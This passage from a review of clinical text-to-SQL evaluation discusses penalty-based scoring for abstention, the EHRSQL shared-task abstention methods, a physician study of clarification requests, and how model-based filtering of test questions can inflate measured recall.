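- 0 points for refusing an answerable question
- −c points for a wrong query, or for any query that responds to an unanswerable question

The final score is the average. The researchers set c to 0, 10, or N, the number of questions in the test. With c = N, one wrong query cancels a perfect score on all the other questions.

For an answerable question, refusing gives up a possible point and a wrong query loses c points. These losses correspond to Q and W, so a system should refuse when its chance of error exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 9.1% for c = 10. Kalai and colleagues' confidence threshold follows the same rule.

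The penalty can reverse a ranking. These are results for two of the systems on 952 questions about flights:

| System | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Classify the question, then write SQL | 88.9% | −2.5% | About −8,600% |
| The same, then look for errors in the SQL | 54.5% | 51.4% | −245.5% |

Raising c from 0 to 10 lowered the first system's score by 91.4 points, which implies that about 9.1% of its responses, or 87, were harmful queries. Adding the error detector reduced that to three. But the detector also rejected so many good queries that at c = 10 the system scored barely above a policy of refusing every question, and at c = N its three errors put it far below that policy. Current models would make fewer errors than these 2024 systems, but the same arithmetic applies, and the choice of c still strongly affects which system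 looks best.

TrustSQL leaves out ambiguous questions because resolving them takes a conversation, so its scores cover only the choice between answering and refusing.

The EHRSQL 2024 shared task, a competition on hospital questions, some of them unanswerable, also used a penalty-based score. *CBR-to-SQL* (Nguyen, Moen and Marttinen, 2026) describes how the entrants decided when to abstain. One team combined several fine-tuned models and required a unanimous vote. Others rejected queries that the model gave a low probability or that failed to run, and another team checked whether repeated attempts agreed. Most of these methods measure uncertainty about the SQL, so they miss any assumption that all the queries share.

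Nguyen and colleagues' system reached a plain accuracy of 89.5% on the competition's data, against 88.2% for the best entrant they list. They warn against comparing the two directly, because the entrants had optimised for the penalty-based score. An entrant that abstained when unsure would lose some correct answers to avoid wrong ones, so it could be safer despite its lower accuracy.

### What physicians needed to clarify

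The calculation needs a figure for how often real questions are ambiguous, and a user study from November 2026 comes closer to providing one than any benchmark does. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had 14 physicians question a demonstration version of MIMIC-IV with records of 100 intensive-care patients. The team, which includes some of SCARE's researchers, also analysed dialogues with seven other healthcare professionals from two pilot studies. The system used GPT-5.4 in the main study and other models in the pilots.

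When participants wrote their own questions, the system asked for clarification after 40 of 161, or 24.8%. When they picked from a list of fully specified questions, it did so after 1 of 56, or 1.8%. The researchers sorted all 42 clarification exchanges by their main cause:

| What was unclear | Exchanges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients to include | 15 | "Patients most recently admitted to the ICU for pneumonia" |
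| How to define a measure | 10 | A "regional distribution", which might go by residence or referral route |
| What to count or group by | 8 | Summary figures for each age group, or a value for each patient |
| Whether the analysis is possible | 5 | A comparison with other countries, for which there are no data |
| Which records to use | 2 | Drugs prescribed, or drugs actually given |
| What an earlier reference means | 2 | "The association above" |

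In 27 of the 42 exchanges, understanding the difficulty required knowledge of medicine or hospital records. In the pneumonia question, for example, "most recent" would be clear if it referred to one patient's last visit, but for a group of patients it doesn't specify how far back to look.

The share of ambiguous questions in SCARE is also almost exactly 24.8%, but the questions are of different kinds. Unclear references make up about a third of SCARE's ambiguous questions but caused only 2 of these 42 exchanges. Bare keywords such as "Sodium?" make up another third and fit none of the study's six categories. A checker's overall recall on SCARE may therefore be a poor predictor of its recall on the questions physicians type.

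The 24.8% is also the share of questions for which the system requested clarification, not the share that people judged ambiguous. Suppose the system wrongly flagged 1.8% of the participants' clear questions, as it did with the prepared ones. The true share of questions needing clarification would then be about 23% if the system caught all of them, and about 34% if it caught only 70%. But some participants complained of excessive clarification, so the system may have wrongly flagged more of their clear questions than this, which would make the true share lower. The participants were also new to this database, and they might write clearer questions about the one they use every day.

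Physicians strongly preferred the version that could hold a conversation. They rated it 85.9 on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, compared with 68.2 for a version that answered each question once, and 13 of the 14 called it much more satisfying. Their main complaint about the single-answer version, which chose an interpretation and explained it, was that they couldn't follow up on an answer. A system that states its assumptions instead of asking could easily allow follow-up questions, so the result doesn't necessarily count against that approach.

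Their satisfaction was not a reliable sign of correct answers. The researchers checked 186 results from the conversational sessions and found 134 (72.0%) correct. Some errors came from counting admissions instead of patients, or adding conditions nobody had requested. About a quarter of the wrong results repeated a mistake from earlier in the same conversation, such as a wrong definition of the patient group. A missed ambiguity can therefore cause more errors in a conversation than in a single answer, because later queries build on it.

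### When models choose the test questions

How researchers select test questions can distort a checker's score even if the set includes clear questions. Sarwar and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Grok-3 Mini Fast all classified it as ambiguous in the intended way. This filter removes badly made questions, and human experts agreed with most of the remaining labels. But it can also remove ambiguities that models have trouble detecting, which a checker is most likely to miss.

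Suppose, for example, that 1,000 questions are ambiguous, 600 obviously and 400 subtly, and a checker catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Its true recall is 66%. If the judges approve 95% of the obvious questions and 25% of the subtle ones, the test set keeps 570 obvious and 100 subtle questions. At the same rates, the checker catches 513 and 30 of these, so its measured recall is 81%.

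Models that unanimously approve a question as judges can still miss its ambiguity as detectors. GPT-4o had approved every question in CLARITY, but when it ran AmbiSQL, it missed 11% of the Spider questions in which one term resembled several column names. As a detector, it had to find the unclear term and the matching columns, which it had been given as a judge.

The ABISS filter could inflate scores on unanswerable questions too. Sullutrone and colleagues drop an unanswerable question if a model's query for it passes their checks. Models do some of the checking, and they might accept a query that relabels an admission location as an address. The filter would then remove a question because models had handled it wrongly, and scores on the remaining questions would be too high.

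Requiring human annotators to agree, as SCARE did, has a similar effect because it removes borderline cases. Real users will ask borderline questions, and even careful readers will disagree about whether the checker was wrong to flag some of them.

The most direct way to predict a checker's errors is to label a random sample of the questions that a hospital or company receives. Labellers should not see the checker's verdicts first, and they should record their disagreements instead of discarding the disputed questions. The sample has to include questions the checker approved, because these include the ambiguous ones it missed. If 10% of questions were ambiguous and the checker performed like Gemini's single pass, a sample of 500 approved questions would contain about 36 ambiguous ones.

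Users see false flags, so these are easier to monitor than misses, which produce no comparable signal. For example, each of AmbiSQL's clarifying questions lets the user abstain if it isn't relevant, so the share of abstentions roughly indicates how many questions were needless.
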